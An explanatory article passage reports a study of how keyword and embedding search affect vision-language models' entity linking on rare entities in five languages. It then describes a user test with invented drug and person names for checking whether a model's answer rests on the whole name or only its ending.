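Retrieval lets a model search a collection of documents before it answers. It can supply facts that the model never learned, however the tokenizer splits the name. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) tested retrieval on entity linking, where a model identifies which Wikipedia article a name or phrase in a text refers to. The texts came with pictures and were in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil or Vietnamese, and the model had to give the title of the English article.

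Pengpun and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-VL 8B, one that reasons in writing before it answers and one that doesn't. They tested each version with no search, with a keyword search, which looks for articles that share words with the query, and with an embedding search, which looks for articles similar in meaning to the query. They defined rare entities as the bottom 5 percent on each of 15 measures, such as how many languages have a Wikipedia article about the entity. The table shows how many percentage points each search added to a model's accuracy.

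| Entities | Reasoning model, embedding search | Reasoning model, keyword search | Non-reasoning model, keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +3.8 | +1.7 | −4.9 |
| Fewest language editions | +18.8 | +12.2 | +12.6 |
| Fewest Wikidata statements | +16.6 | +12.1 | +10.1 |
| Fewest outgoing links in Wikidata | +15.8 | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| Fewest Wikidata qualifiers | +15.7 | +12.5 | +8.1 |
| Fewest Wikipedia categories | +8.6 | +2.0 | +0.4 |

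Keyword search lowered the non-reasoning model's overall accuracy from 83.5 to 78.6 percent but raised it on most of the rare groups. Pengpun and colleagues explain this difference by what the model could already answer without search. It searched three or four times per question without reasoning, which filled its prompt with irrelevant articles. These could turn a correct answer about a common entity into a wrong one, but the model often had no correct answer about a rare entity to begin with, so even messy search results helped. The reasoning model searched less often and more precisely, and its accuracy improved on both common and rare entities.

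The gain almost vanished for entities with few Wikipedia categories. Their articles may also be short, which would give a keyword search less text to match, though Pengpun and colleagues don't test this.

Without search, the two versions did about equally well on rare entities, which is good evidence that models struggle with these entities mainly because they lack the knowledge rather than because they fail to use it. Reasoning can make a model more cautious, as it did with invented drugs, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Search didn't remove the problem either. The best system identified 87.9 percent of all entities but only 63.9 percent of those with the fewest language editions. Every entity in the test had an English Wikipedia article, so the results don't cover people too obscure to have one. The task also tests only whether a model can identify an entity, which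 it must do before it can recall facts about it.

In 72 percent of the best system's errors, the search never returned the right article. One Japanese text used 米, a newspaper abbreviation for the United States, but the model misread it as a surname and searched for "Mi surname" instead of the country. The search can also rank the right article too low. For an Indonesian text about Kinabalu, a parliamentary constituency, the search ranked the city of Kota Kinabalu first and the constituency ninth, and the model chose the city.

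Misspelled names could cause similar failures, although Pengpun and colleagues didn't test them. A keyword search that matches whole words would find nothing for the surname in "Stan Covaleski" if the article spells it "Coveleski". An embedding search tolerates misspellings better, but its model also splits rare names into tokens, so it can represent an unfamiliar name poorly or place it near the wrong one. It also returns the closest articles even when none matches. A search for the invented drug dimicillin would probably return articles about real penicillins, making it easier for a model to attribute their effects to dimicillin. A search tool should show how closely each result matches the name, and the model should be able to answer that it found nothing.

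### Checking whether an answer depends on the whole name

A user can test for the affix shortcut without access to the model's internals. The method is to ask the same question about four versions of a name, much as Mo and colleagues did with drugs. Ribociclib, the cancer drug tested in the MONALISA trials, would give these versions:

| Version | What it keeps from the real name |
|---|---|
| ribociclib | stem and ending |
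| dimiciclib | ending only |
| riboglimto | stem only |
| dimiglimto | neither |

The question should ask for something that the ending of the drug's name can't reveal, such as "Which clinical trials tested this drug?" Each version needs a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. To test what the model has learned, web search should be off.

If the model names the MONALISA trials for ribociclib and doesn't recognize the other three, its answer depends on the whole name. If it also describes trials of dimiciclib, it is probably basing its answer on the ending, and its answer about ribociclib deserves less trust. If it describes trials of dimiglimto too, the question alone is enough to make it invent an answer. The result can depend on the stem, so it helps to try several invented ones. A search should confirm that none of the invented names belongs to a real product.

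The same test works for people's names. If a model gives an Italian birthplace for both a real person with an Italian-sounding surname and an invented person whose surname has the same ending, its answer about the real person may be a guess. The test can't show that an answer is true, because a model may recognize a name and still have the facts wrong. A dose or a trial result still needs checking against a reliable source.
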